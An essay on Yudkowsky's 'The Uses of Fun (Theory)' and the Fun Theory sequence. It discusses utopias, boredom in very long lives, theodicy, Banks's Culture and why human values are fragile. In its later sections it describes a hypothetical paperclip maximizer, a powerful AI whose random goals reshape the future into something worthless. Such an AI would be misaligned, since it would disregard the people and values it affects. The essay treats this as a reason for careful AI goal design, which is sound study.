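# Yudkowsky's "The Uses of Fun (Theory)" and the Place of Fun Theory in Friendly AI

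## What is fun theory, and what did Yudkowsky say it was for?

Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of what makes a life worth living over a very long time, and of whether such a life could run out of things worth doing. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He developed the subject in a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", one of the shorter posts, explains why he was studying it. It was published on 2 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, and is now on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter on *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reader's 2012 reply to the series, recalled that LessWrong started with Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts.

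The post opens with a passage from a 1943 essay by George Orwell, which Yudkowsky cites as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Orwell doubts that anyone wants to live in a utopia of the kind H. G. Wells wrote about, and says that the wish not to wake up in a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms" has become a political motive. He takes Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* to express the same fear of the rational, pleasure-seeking society that modern people have the power to build. Orwell was a socialist criticizing his own side's picture of success. Yudkowsky wanted people to look forward to a future of very powerful technology, and he had the same problem with his own side's picture of that future.

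Yudkowsky gives three reasons for talking about fun theory, "some more important than others", but doesn't rank them. The first is that people may lose the motivation to create the future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. "It takes hope to sign up for cryonics", he writes, referring to the freezing of the dead in case later medicine can revive them. Opponents of much longer lives, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, benefit from the lack of attractive pictures, because describing a long life that somebody would want is a more effective reply than finding a flaw in their argument.

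Yudkowsky's next use for fun theory concerns religion. He thinks people who give up their faith without learning the deeper arguments against it risk drifting back. Theodicy is the attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil. Yudkowsky calls fun theory "the fully general reply to theodicy" because it lets these people see that the present world falls short even as a training ground for self-reliance and personal responsibility.

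The last reason concerns AI. Working through the details of a good life shows that eudaimonia is complicated, which "helps you appreciate just how worthless a galaxy would end up looking" after an optimiser with a utility function "rolled up at random" had reshaped it. He argues that people who assume any mind would have curiosity or happiness will expect a future without humans to be valuable anyway, so Friendly AI will seem unnecessary to them.

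### The vocabulary of the third reason

*Eudaimonia* is the Greek philosophers' word for a life that goes well as a whole, which may need more than pleasant feelings. LessWrong's wiki entry *Fun Theory* lists love, learning, challenge and aesthetic stimulation alongside pleasure. It describes a society that maximises only pleasure, where people stimulate the right parts of their brains for eternity and pursue nothing else, which is usually called wireheading. In *Free to Optimize*, the post immediately before "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", Yudkowsky argues that people may also have preferences about the world outside their heads. For someone who wants to steer their own life, a convincing belief that they are steering it is not enough. If he is right, no measure of how people feel, however accurate, could fully capture eudaimonia.

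A *utility function* is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and an agent can be described as seeking the highest score. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the largest total. The standard hypothetical example is the *paperclip maximizer*, a powerful AI whose only goal is something worthless to us, such as the number of paperclips. Suppose it can choose between 400 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or none. The gamble averages 500 paperclips, so it gambles. People affect its calculation only if they affect the number of paperclips. The AI need not be stupid or hostile to anyone. Yudkowsky's point is that complex challenges, novelty, individualism, self-awareness and experienced happiness are not part of its score.

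Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the corresponding goals "supergoals" and "subgoals" and worked through the arithmetic that connects them. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, which comes entirely from A. If the desirability of A later falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the desirability of E falls to 8.35, even though E is still just as likely to lead to A. Similarly, an AI might well seek out new experiences because they help it to make paperclips, but it would give them up as soon as they stopped helping, which is not how people feel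 about novelty.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI whose goals are chosen so that its actions are good for people. His 2001 treatise describes it in terms of outward behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in any system advanced enough to make real-world plans. He did not mean the name to suggest that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky split the work into content (an AI that makes a given decision correctly), acquisition (an AI that can learn what is friendly) and structure (an AI that wants to learn it). He thought content was a very small part of the design, and wrote that theorising about it was great fun but "worse than useless" without a theory of acquisition and structure.

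### The sequence around the post

Yudkowsky used the phrase long before the series. He opens *Fun Theory*, a page on his personal website dated 25 January 2002, by asking how much fun there is in the universe, whether eternal life will be boring, whether a steady increase in fun takes exponentially growing intelligence, and whether a being far beyond human must have artificial danger to enjoy itself. A note at the top of the page now directs readers to the LessWrong sequence, which has made it obsolete.

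The sequence began on 17 December 2008 with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun". GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory*, an index on an alternative front end to LessWrong, dates Yudkowsky's guide to the finished series to 25 January 2009 and "31 Laws of Fun", a summary for writers, to the next day. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts by topic, not by date. "The Uses of Fun (Theory)" was the twelfth to be published, though its place next to last in that list makes it look like a summing-up. Yudkowsky was giving his reasons for the project with more than half of it unwritten. The fourteen posts still to come included the ones on boredom, on sympathy between minds, and on why a better future would frighten us. When he says in "The Uses of Fun (Theory)" that utopias are hard to construct, for reasons he will go into later, he is referring to these later posts.

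Those 26 posts cover very different kinds of questions. Some are close to arithmetic. According to LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2009 Articles Summaries*, the gist of one post is that if a mind must use exponentially more resources over time to go on living well, its life lasts "mere millennia" even with a galaxy to draw on. If its needs doubled every thirty years, for example, they would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> in three thousand years. Other posts are about how to arrange ordinary life, such as whether extra options always help the person who gets them, or how much a powerful helper may do for people before their lives stop being their own. There are also posts on altering human emotions, and several on how to imagine a *eutopia*, Yudkowsky's word for a better world that people would actually want to live in.

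AI comes up throughout the Fun Theory series, though most of the series is not about it. The series appeared when Overcoming Bias was publishing so much about machine intelligence and its consequences that, according to LessWrong, the blog soon afterwards put a two-month moratorium on the topic and returned to human rationality.

In the guide of 25 January, Yudkowsky restates the three uses in the same order. He now directs the point about motivation against conservatives who treat the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against longer lives, and at times against the whole Enlightenment ideal of a better future. He adds to the reply to theodicy that you would not want to go to the heavens religions describe. In the passage on AI, he repeats the line about the worthless galaxy almost word for word, then adds that the complexity of eudaimonia is part of a wider thesis about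 the complexity of value, and that it "supplies motivation to create AIs with precisely chosen goal systems".

Later readers continued to present the uses of fun theory together. *Seq Rerun The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, a page from a group rereading of Yudkowsky's old posts, summarizes them in one sentence. The summary brings the number of uses to five by separating replies to critics of progress from inspiration for its supporters, and the case against a benevolent designer from the case against heavens. It ends with the point that complex values call for "a correspondingly strong effort of AI design".

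### What could show a claim of fun theory to be wrong

Yudkowsky builds fun theory on a view of ethics from his earlier posts, in which goodness is nothing beyond things like truth, happiness and sentient life. *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* concludes that, since human values have no supernatural source, we can reasonably try to understand what we want, and nobody has the authority to rule that the future should not be fun. The guide's arguments therefore ultimately depend on the reader's judgment of whether, on reflection, "this is what you would actually want for yourself and others".

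These are appeals to considered judgement. No experiment could establish by itself that a life of one's own making is better than a life of well-arranged pleasures. Yudkowsky describes both and asks which one the reader would choose. The words "on reflection" still exclude many answers. According to the rerun page, people who try to picture utopia tend to imagine the moment of good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") when they should be imagining an ordinary day ten years later. A person who makes that mistake is wrong by their own standards, and a fuller description can help them see it. So one test of a claim is to fill in the missing detail and see whether people still judge it the same way.

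Some claims also have factual premises that psychologists can check. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky warns that extra choices can leave people worse off, partly because losses hurt more than equal gains please, so people with many options dwell on the ones they didn't take. The warning would lose much of its support if most people didn't react this way. Even if they do, the warning doesn't follow directly, because somebody might value having the choice enough to put up with the regret, and measuring regret can't show that they are mistaken.

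Disagreement is harder to deal with. Under the post of 2 January, one early commenter remarked that the society of *Brave New World* had seemed like quite an improvement. Another replied that Huxley's society was stable and not improving, while ours has some chance of becoming much better. Reflection ought to work this way, with one person pointing out a feature that the other may have missed. But the first commenter could consider the point and still prefer Huxley's world, and then more argument would not resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky is asking what we want for others as well as for ourselves, so he needs a fair amount of overlap in what different people would want after reflection. How much overlap there is seems to be an open empirical question.

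Yudkowsky's three uses do not all require the same amount of fun theory. A picture of the future can give hope to people who find it attractive, even if others do not. To argue against theodicy, Yudkowsky says explicitly, nobody has to work out the best possible world; it is enough to envision strict improvements on this one. Two people with quite different ideas of a good life can agree that a galaxy of paperclips contains neither.

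### Motivation and specification

The guide's phrase "supplies motivation" presents fun theory as a reason to choose an AI's goals with great care, but not as a choice of those goals. Yudkowsky's post of 2 January presents it the same way. There he tries to change what his readers expect, calling fun theory "one more step" in the long project of getting people to stop assuming that things will turn out well regardless. He adds that he had already said a great deal about this and that it did not seem to be enough.

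Yudkowsky knew that writing the goals would be a different sort of work. In 2001 he summarized friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that the summary was meant to make sense to fellow humans, not to a young AI. Human readers know what "involuntary" covers from a lifetime of knowing people, and they understand "novelty" and "challenge" in the fun theory posts because they already have the tastes in question. In *Free to Optimize*, he separates deciding what we want from building an AI that respects it. He jokes that once we can say firmly that we do not want an AI to fool us about who is running our lives, building an agent that respects this wish is "a mere matter of Friendly AI", though that part is hard.

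The boundary between motivation and design is not entirely clear. One post in the sequence, "Nonperson Predicates", addresses the design problem of ensuring that an AI's detailed model of a human being is not itself a person who can suffer. LessWrong's wiki entry says that fun theory "must seek to maximize the value system that we have", which sounds much more like a target than the guide's sentence about motivation does. Yudkowsky ended *31 Laws of Fun* by leaving it "as an exercise to the reader" to satisfy all its requirements at once, and admitted that he had not happened to write about humour. He already had a separate proposal for the aim of an actual AI, coherent extrapolated volition, which dates from 2004. Under it, the machine would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

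## How does fun theory judge utopias, heavens and the world we have?

Yudkowsky's first reason for fun theory, motivation, assumes that people join a common project partly because they look forward to what it will bring. If unattractive pictures of the future keep people away from a worthwhile project, the future will be worse for their absence. Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn't Into the Future* offers some support for this assumption, citing several behavioural studies that suggest we put less value on things we can't clearly imagine. However, the article deals with matters like saving for retirement, not joining a movement. Anger about the present can also recruit people.

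Orwell would probably have agreed about the anger. Yudkowsky quotes an essay that Orwell published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* on 20 December 1943, under the pseudonym John Freeman. In it, Orwell goes through failed attempts to describe permanent happiness, from William Morris's *News from Nowhere* to the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels*. By contrast, he finds the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because Christmas comes only once a year. He suspects that people can imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain, and compares the inventor of a utopia to a man with toothache who believes he would be happy for ever if it stopped.

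Yudkowsky accepts the complaint but draws a different lesson from it. Orwell concludes that the real aim of socialism is human brotherhood, that people don't die in civil wars for the sake of central heating, and that trying to foresee the later stages in detail "merely confuses the issue". He does not think his movement needs a more attractive picture of the future, but Yudkowsky thinks his own does. One of Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, that each person's life should keep getting better, offers a way round Orwell's diagnosis. People could compare this year with last year, so nobody would have to be miserable to supply the contrast.

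Fiction may also make good worlds look duller than they would be. In *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes scoring every scene in the 20 most profitable films, giving characters a point for each scene they won and subtracting one for each they lost. The villains usually finished ahead. Storytellers need constant problems to hold an audience, so a novel set in a pleasant place may bore readers who would happily live there.

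### Boredom and the very long life

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, is one of the opponents Yudkowsky names. Kass argued against conquering ageing in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, which the magazine First Things published in May 2001. He asks whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 percent more games, and whether a Don Juan would feel better after 1,250 seductions than after 1,000. He also thinks that a limited lifespan makes people take life seriously, that beauty and love depend on things passing away, and that someone who cannot die cannot be noble.

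The Council was less one-sided than Yudkowsky's description of it. It counted the chance to start a second career, or to try again at something important, as a real benefit of longer life, and it accepted that the advantages might well outweigh the dangers for an individual considered alone. Kass (2003) presented an essay on biotechnology as his own view, not the Council's. Reason's *You Shouldn't Live So Long* reports that one member, the philosopher Michael Sandel, challenged the critics of longer life by asking whether people showed more of the virtues a century ago, when average life expectancy was 48, and if so, whether we should wish for shorter lives.

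Sandel's question weakens the argument that our present lifespan is about right, but it doesn't help someone who can't picture a good thousandth year. Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Susan Ertz, who joked that many of the people longing for immortality can't fill a rainy Sunday afternoon. He says the joke will sound like an argument as long as nobody can imagine what to do with the afternoon, so he wants a counterexample as well as a refutation. The boredom objection is a claim about every very long life, so one convincing exception would answer it. Existing visions of the future didn't provide one. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined superintelligences keeping humans as pets, which Yudkowsky says "doesn't sound quite Utopian".

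The best-known version of the boredom objection comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek that later became an opera. *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012) recounts that when she is 42, her father gives her an elixir, and she lives for another 300 years without ageing. She could then take the elixir again, but she is bored with her existence and chooses to die. Williams holds that death is an evil, but also that immortality "would be, where conceivable at all, intolerable" (quoted in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*).

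Williams derives both claims, which sound inconsistent, from what he calls categorical desires. Pomona College's *Williams on immortality* contrasts these with an itch, which you can deal with by scratching it or by ceasing to itch. A parent's wish to see a child safe is different, because losing the wish would not satisfy it. Desires like that give people a reason to stay alive, and death is bad because it frustrates them. But Williams thinks a person of a fixed character will eventually use them up. He also asks why, if the character changes enough to keep producing new ones, the person of 42 should care about the stranger who will have them. Kass similarly says that choosing immortality means choosing a great good "only on the condition of turning into someone else".

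Yudkowsky had already replied to the fear of boredom, though without naming Williams, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, a 2002 page on his personal website. He tries to show that at least one kind of fun can never run out, which would be enough to defeat the objection. His candidate is solving new and complex problems that break down into subproblems and sub-subproblems.

Yudkowsky starts with the worry that smarter minds will get bored faster. Working out how to solve your first Rubik's Cube is fun, but solving the next one is much less fun. A human may find a four-dimensional version new, while a more intelligent mind sees the same problem again. Yudkowsky agrees that this mind will tire of our puzzles, but says it will also understand puzzles that we can't, just as humans can enjoy problems that are beyond apes. There are a great many to find. With 10 binary digits, you can write 1,024 different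 problem descriptions, and with 20 digits, more than a million. Most of these would describe nothing interesting, and he admits he has no proof that the supply of *comprehensible* problems grows in the same way.

The puzzles must also matter to the person solving them. Yudkowsky proposes attaching emotions to the parts of a task as well as to the whole, so that tension builds as a subgoal comes near. Similarly, people enjoy a meal as they taste and chew it, rather than getting one burst of pleasure for the calories consumed. He thinks the rewards have to accompany real discoveries, so he rules out simply switching off boredom or turning up the pleasure.

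This reply to Williams denies that a growing mind must run out of things to want, but growth brings back his question of whether the future person would be a stranger. One of the later laws helps here: people should get smarter fast enough to take in their old experiences, but no faster than they can absorb the new intelligence. A ten-year-old doesn't share the interests of the adult she will become, but she still has good reason to want to grow up. If each stage of a long life grows out of the one before in this way, the person at the end need not be a stranger. Nobody knows whether that holds over ten thousand years.

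Other philosophers attack Williams's first step. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) calls John Martin Fischer's "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" one of the most influential replies. Fischer argues that some pleasures, such as music, food, sex and prayer, are repeatable if they come in a varied mixture and not too often. According to an account of his work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Samuel Scheffler points out that Williams's argument counts against any very long life, not just an endless one. The same account adds that nobody knows whether a real person would feel as Elina did after 342 years. A single fictional character can't show that everybody would get bored, though she makes it plausible that some people would.

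Kass makes a concession that helps Yudkowsky more than any of this. He grants that the desire to understand may not need mortality as a spur, since "there is never too much time to learn and to understand", and that the best friendships may also be able to grow indefinitely. He calls these rare exceptions, but one of them is the kind of fun Yudkowsky chose as his counterexample. They still disagree about how many people it could sustain.

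In *Artificial Fun*, Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy (2016) tried to make the question about supply precise. They define a function, fun(x, y), that is true when mind x can turn information y into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the process ("process fun"). Euclid had both when he proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euler, who knew the result, could still get process fun from finding a different proof. Washing the dishes gives most of us neither. A person has infinite fun available if the function is true for infinitely many values of y, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that this holds for anyone. Their definition is also too broad. Read literally, it makes every new fact fun, including each entry in a telephone directory, although they note that many novelties are boring.

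The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests that supply may not be the main difficulty. Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people can. He thinks the feeling of boredom would be easy to remove there, but people would have lost most of their practical reasons for making an effort. Yudkowsky's problem-solver could have endless puzzles and know that a machine had already solved them all. Bostrom looks for replacements such as activities worth doing for their own sake and purposes that people set themselves, as players do in a game, though games fare worse under Yudkowsky's laws.

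### The laws of fun, and the Culture as a test case

The 2002 essay could not have given many people hope. Yudkowsky ended up telling fiction writers that they still couldn't use it to write stories present-day readers would enjoy, because life in such a world would require different emotions. The *31 Laws of Fun*, published seven years later, are advice for those writers. Most of the laws concern challenge, strength, control, other people or altering minds.

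Under the laws about challenge, the author should remove drudgery but keep difficulty, and should include new experiences that teach people something. A commenter's experience, described under *High Challenge*, one of the posts behind these laws, is a small piece of evidence for them. The commenter was fairly wealthy, quite fit and free to do almost anything, and had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years on the computer game *World of Warcraft*. Under the laws about strength, people should also meet their challenges with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build, as hunter-gatherers strung their own bows. Offering people a way to skip a challenge makes it feel less real even if they refuse.

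Yudkowsky wants stable rules that are the same for everyone, rather than a benevolent power that arranges each life. Actions should have lasting consequences, which a life spent playing one excellent video game after another would lack. The more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to unlock. He thinks we suffer from comparing ourselves with six billion rivals when our ancestors lived in bands of about 50. He also warns against artificially perfect lovers, because dealing with real minds is one of the most complicated and valuable things we do. In the laws about minds, he advises changing the environment first and preferring small mental changes to large ones. This is much more cautious than the 2002 essay, where he saw no point in being too faithful to the human way of life.

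In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky applies these ideas to the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes it as a civilization formed by seven or eight humanoid species. Its people neither use nor need money. They live in perfect health for about four hundred years, choose how they look, and can release drugs from glands in their brains. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats. Yudkowsky calls the Culture the utopia to beat, and it is a partial exception to Orwell's rule that nobody finds a utopia appealing. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) list Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among Banks's declared admirers, though people can enjoy the novels without wanting to live in the Culture.

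The Culture satisfies several of the laws. It has got rid of drudgery and illness, and its people have bodies and senses they can enjoy. It does badly on challenge, because its very complicated games have no lasting consequences and the rest of life is neither hard nor surprising. It does worse on strength, because people get what they want by asking a Mind for it. They also don't get any smarter with age, and Yudkowsky suspects this is connected to their choice to die after four centuries.

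His main complaint is about the Minds. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children and leaves them "just along for the ride". Even a Mind that never meddled would have this effect. Yudkowsky asks whether the reader would prefer the same technology, wealth, health and freedom with no Minds to take over the role of main character. An imaginary opponent objects that you can't remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a necessary evil, so the opponent has already admitted that they have a drawback.

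Banks answers the feeling of uselessness with good works. Through its Contact section, the Culture interferes in less advanced societies for their benefit, and the narrator of *Consider Phlebas* calls this the only justification for its people's easy lives. Yudkowsky finds this position unstable. If those lives are good, they need no justification, and if they aren't, he would change them. The work would also end when the Culture ran out of people to help, and the Minds could do it better.

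Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended the Culture. One argued that its humans do need the Minds, to protect them from the would-be conquerors that every human society produces. That gives the Minds a use but doesn't make anyone feel less overshadowed. A more fundamental objection concerns Yudkowsky's alternative, in which people slowly grow into Minds themselves. Out of six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and everyone else will then be overshadowed by a former neighbour. Preventing this would restrict one person's growth because others aren't ready for it. So the laws about strength and about other people can conflict, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for deciding between them.

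### The present world as a failed utopia

The second reason for fun theory comes from applying the same test to the world we live in. Yudkowsky attributes to Epicurus the ancient argument that a god both willing and able to prevent evil would have done so. A believer can answer that a world without suffering would be as lifeless as one of H. G. Wells's utopias, with nothing to strive for and no responsibility. Yudkowsky thinks an atheist who can't describe anything better has no good reply.

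Fun theory gives the atheist an argument that accepts the believer's standards. Suppose self-reliance and responsibility are worth some pain. Yudkowsky's example is a person who permanently loses both legs because somebody else crashed into their car. If carelessness led only to a painful blister, people could still learn to take care. That world would be a strict improvement, meaning better in some respect and worse in none. A good designer with unlimited power would have chosen it, so the atheist needs to find only one such improvement.

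A believer can deny that the improvement would come without loss. In the soul-making theodicy, which the philosopher John Hick put into its modern form in the 1960s, God allows hardship because people develop character by facing it. Hick thought that if suffering were always in proportion to what people deserved or could learn from, it would no longer inspire deep compassion or sacrifice. Kass's point about nobility is similar. Yudkowsky had himself worried in *Singularity Fun Theory* that in a friendly universe nobody may ever get to save the life of someone they love. He would be content if such acts became rare, as long as everyone had a chance to do at least one.

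This shows that a world with no serious harm would lose something. But today's amount of harm is much harder to justify as the least that compassion requires, since a world with one fewer crippling accident would still offer plenty of chances to help. A believer can still say that God may have reasons we can't see. Fun theory can answer theodicies that give suffering a purpose we can examine, but it has no answer to this one, so Yudkowsky overstates its reach when he calls it "the fully general reply to theodicy".

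The other traditional defence appeals to free will. One commenter on Yudkowsky's guide to the series wrote that his utopia sounded like the Garden of Eden without the apple, with God telling two people to go out and create, explore and enjoy a very large world. The commenter argued that Eden is better with the apple, because obedience to the good is worth nothing if evil is impossible. Another reader replied that an Eden with a *reversible* way out would surely be better still, and a third said that most religions believe the way out is reversible.

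The reversible apple is a strict improvement of the kind Yudkowsky asks for, because people keep the choice and a mistake does less harm. A believer might object that a choice you can always take back isn't a serious one. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, since he would let people who are strong enough to hurt themselves do so. But his laws also warn against surrounding people with dangerous temptations that they must resist every day, and fruit on a low branch is barely protected. Redemption, for those who believe in it, may undo the sin without giving anyone back their legs in this life, and free will does not obviously explain the harm done by earthquakes.

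The argument could in principle support the opposite conclusion. Another commenter said that if a fairly complete theory of fun showed ours to be the best of all possible worlds, that would be a reason to believe in God.

### Heaven, and the danger of imagining too well

Yudkowsky's example of a heaven that nobody would really want to go to is the Christian one of endless hymn-singing, which people can't admit is dull because they feel they ought to enjoy it. A commenter under *31 Laws of Fun*, an agnostic with two years of Bible college, objected that the Bible doesn't describe heaven this way. The commenter said that its only substantial description of heaven is in the last two chapters of Revelation, where God wipes away every tear and there is no more death or pain. The commenter added that the golden city in those chapters is symbolic and that the singing comes earlier, in chapter 15,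 during the apocalypse. Another commenter replied that "Christian heaven" ordinarily means heaven as Christians now imagine it.

Both have a point. The popular picture is relevant to whether people look forward to heaven. But an argument against Christianity itself has to address the doctrine, which describes heaven in so little detail that the laws can hardly be applied to it.

Yudkowsky sees some merit in leaving a good future undescribed. In *Eutopia is Scary* he argues that most utopias are too comforting, and that a better world ought to shock us as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin. To test this, he invented a world full of arguably good ideas that offended him. In that world, discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film. He found the world so attractive that he had to make a serious effort not to be drawn in. He had not seen Banks's Culture affect anyone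 this way, and he suspected that the danger is greatest when a world suits one person too well.

He returned to the danger on 16 January 2009 in "Seduced by Imagination". According to the summary in MinibearRex (2013), *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*, detailed pleasant scenarios can drain people's emotional energy and make them forget how little they know about the future. The only evidence is self-reports from him and his readers, and these differ. One reader of *Eutopia is Scary* wrote that the fun theory posts had made them much happier, because they had previously assumed that everyone would die in a catastrophe. Another connected one of his fictional worlds with a period of suicidal thoughts.

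Yudkowsky therefore wants fun theory to give enough detail to justify hope, but not so much that people would rather daydream about the future than work for it. In the post of 2 January, he advises thinking vaguely about the future's hopes and specifically about the past's horrors, and spending most of one's time in the present. Orwell, who wanted a broad direction without detailed prophecy, could have accepted most of this advice.

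## Would a future shaped by other values be worth anything?

Yudkowsky's third reason for fun theory is a reply to people who don't much mind the idea of a future without humans. He thinks they have made an error of subtraction, and his argument against them has five steps:

1. People imagine a nonhuman future by taking a few obviously human traits out of the picture.
2. What remains, such as novelty, awareness and enjoyment, is human too. We have it because of the way our ancestors evolved.
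3. A utility function "rolled up at random" would give no weight to any of it.
4. A powerful AI with that function would therefore turn the future into something with almost no value.
5. So if people are going to build such an AI, a good future depends on somebody choosing its goals with care.

Fun theory mainly supports step 2 by showing how much a word like "novelty" covers. Most of the controversy is about steps 3 and 4.

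Yudkowsky made the case at more length in *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009). He claims that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.) An imaginary critic calls this bigoted, because a galaxy of agents nothing like us could take great interest in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that he has no problem with strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and that this is what the future looks like if things go right. But he doesn't think it would happen by default, because the wish for a varied and surprising universe is one of our own values, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't have it. He once held the critic's view, after a childhood of reading science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens for not looking human.

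### Losing one value at a time

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with nearly all of our values could be almost as bad as one with none of them. He describes three minds that each lack a single thing.

One mind has no sense of boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything outside itself. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any experience they liked. The last mind doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

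He says that more than one such omission would be fatal by itself, though not that every one would be. But these are appeals to the reader's judgement, and some readers judge differently. One commenter on his earlier posts saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our duties to prevent suffering elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), says that several of his friends endorse endless repetition of the best experiences, or a life in experience machines.

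Each of the three omissions also removes a whole kind of value, so they can't show that giving novelty a bit too little weight would be as bad as leaving it out. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that these omissions are rather specific ways for values to be "slightly different".

### How long an efficient agent stays curious

Yudkowsky had already examined the boredom case in *In Praise of Boredom*, published on 18 January 2009. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thinks that losing any one would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. Human boredom is selective. We want to get bored with playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time, but not with breathing or changing our minds in response to evidence. In between, we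 want what he calls a steady trickle of novelty, which teaches us things we didn't know.

Evolution may have given us a taste for exploring because it helped our ancestors, but we now enjoy exploring for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. A paperclip maximizer would explore only to find better ways of making paperclips. As further research brought smaller improvements, it would spend less time thinking and more time using the best method it had found.

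An invented example, which isn't Yudkowsky's, shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 turns. On each turn it can try a new game, which pays a random amount between 0 and 1, or replay the best game it has found so far. Call that game's payoff x, and the number of turns left T. A new game pays ½ on average, so trying one costs x − ½ on the current turn. The new game beats the old best with probability 1 − x, and by (1 − x)/2 on average when it does, so it adds (1 − x)²/2 to the expected payoff of each later turn. Trying is worthwhile as long as

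T(1 − x)²/2 > x − ½.

With T close to a million, the two sides balance at about x = 0.999. One new game in a thousand is better than that, so the agent finds one after about 1,000 tries and plays it for the remaining 999,000 turns. This is the right choice by the agent's own standards, because it collects about 999,000 points, while an agent that tried something new on every turn would collect about 500,000.

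Now suppose the agent values novelty for itself, and gets a bonus whenever it plays a game for the first time. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent still settles down as before, after trying about 1,600 games. With any bonus above 0.5, it never plays the same game twice. Yudkowsky imagines aliens somewhat like this, who might look at one day in the life of one human and ignore the rest of us. Their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

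Unlike both, human boredom builds up with repetition and fades with rest, as one of Yudkowsky's readers observed about eating strawberries every six months. To reproduce it, a designer would have to decide how fast it builds up, how fast it fades and what counts as the same game. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the details matter. Some details don't, however, since the agent behaves exactly the same way with a bonus of 0.6 as with one of 0.9.

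A changing world also keeps the agent exploring. If the payoffs of all the games change at random every 1,000 turns, the agent explores for just over 30 turns after each change and then settles on a new favourite. It tries more than 30,000 games in all, but still spends about 97% of its time repeating favourites.

### Would a useful mind get bored anyway?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, called boredom "a universal instrumental value". An agent searching a large unexplored space does badly if it keeps returning to the same spot, so any competent searcher will behave as if it were bored. He thought Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer stopped exploring only because the example let it run out of things to find. The same objection applies to the million-turn agent, whose games can never yield more than 1. It would search for much longer if there were always some chance of finding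 a far better game.

But one of Tyler's examples shows why this didn't satisfy Yudkowsky. Tyler said a gold-mining machine will get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. That boredom helps it get more gold, but the efficiency of the search wouldn't make a galaxy dug up by such machines any more interesting to live in.

Other readers have argued that competition would keep the world changing, so only minds that went on learning would stay powerful. This is a better argument, but it depends on competition lasting, and Yudkowsky was worried about a single AI that had left all its rivals behind. Another reader predicted that the life of a paperclip maximizer could fill many very interesting books, because it would have to solve harder problems than we do. That may be true, but nobody would be around to read them. In a comment, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a medium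 chance of sharing our taste for novelty, and a paperclip maximizer a low chance.

John David Pressman, who writes about language models, makes the most detailed case for optimism in his November 2025 essay *Varieties of Doom*. He asks whether AIs that replaced us would have the qualities Yudkowsky wants in a good future, and estimates the probability of each.

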